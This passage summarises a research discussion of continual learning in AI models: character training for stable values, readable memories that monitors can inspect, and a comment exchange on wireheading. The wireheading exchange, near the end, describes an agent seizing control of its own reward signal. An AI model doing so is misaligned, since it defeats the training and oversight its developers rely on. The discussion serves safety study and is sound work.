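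The researchers are cautiously optimistic that better character training, which teaches a model a stable set of values, will make those values harder to override. A developer could repeat a little of this training every day before putting the updated model back into use. They also see benefits in persistent learning itself:

- Readable memories would give monitors more to inspect than a model's reasoning in the moment.
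- Developers could quickly correct a model that behaves badly in a new situation, although methods that teach skills well may not teach values equally well.
- An honest model that remembers its past actions could explain them better.

One commenter says that what an agent chooses to remember may reveal its values better than what it says, because those choices are harder to fake. The commenter also criticizes the post for leaving out wireheading, in which an agent takes control of its own reward signal. The person replying agrees that continual learning makes wireheading more likely but considers it less central, since a model could also take control of its reward during ordinary training. A reconstruction memory has no reward signal while it is in use, so the risk applies to systems like Composer, which keep training on reward after release.
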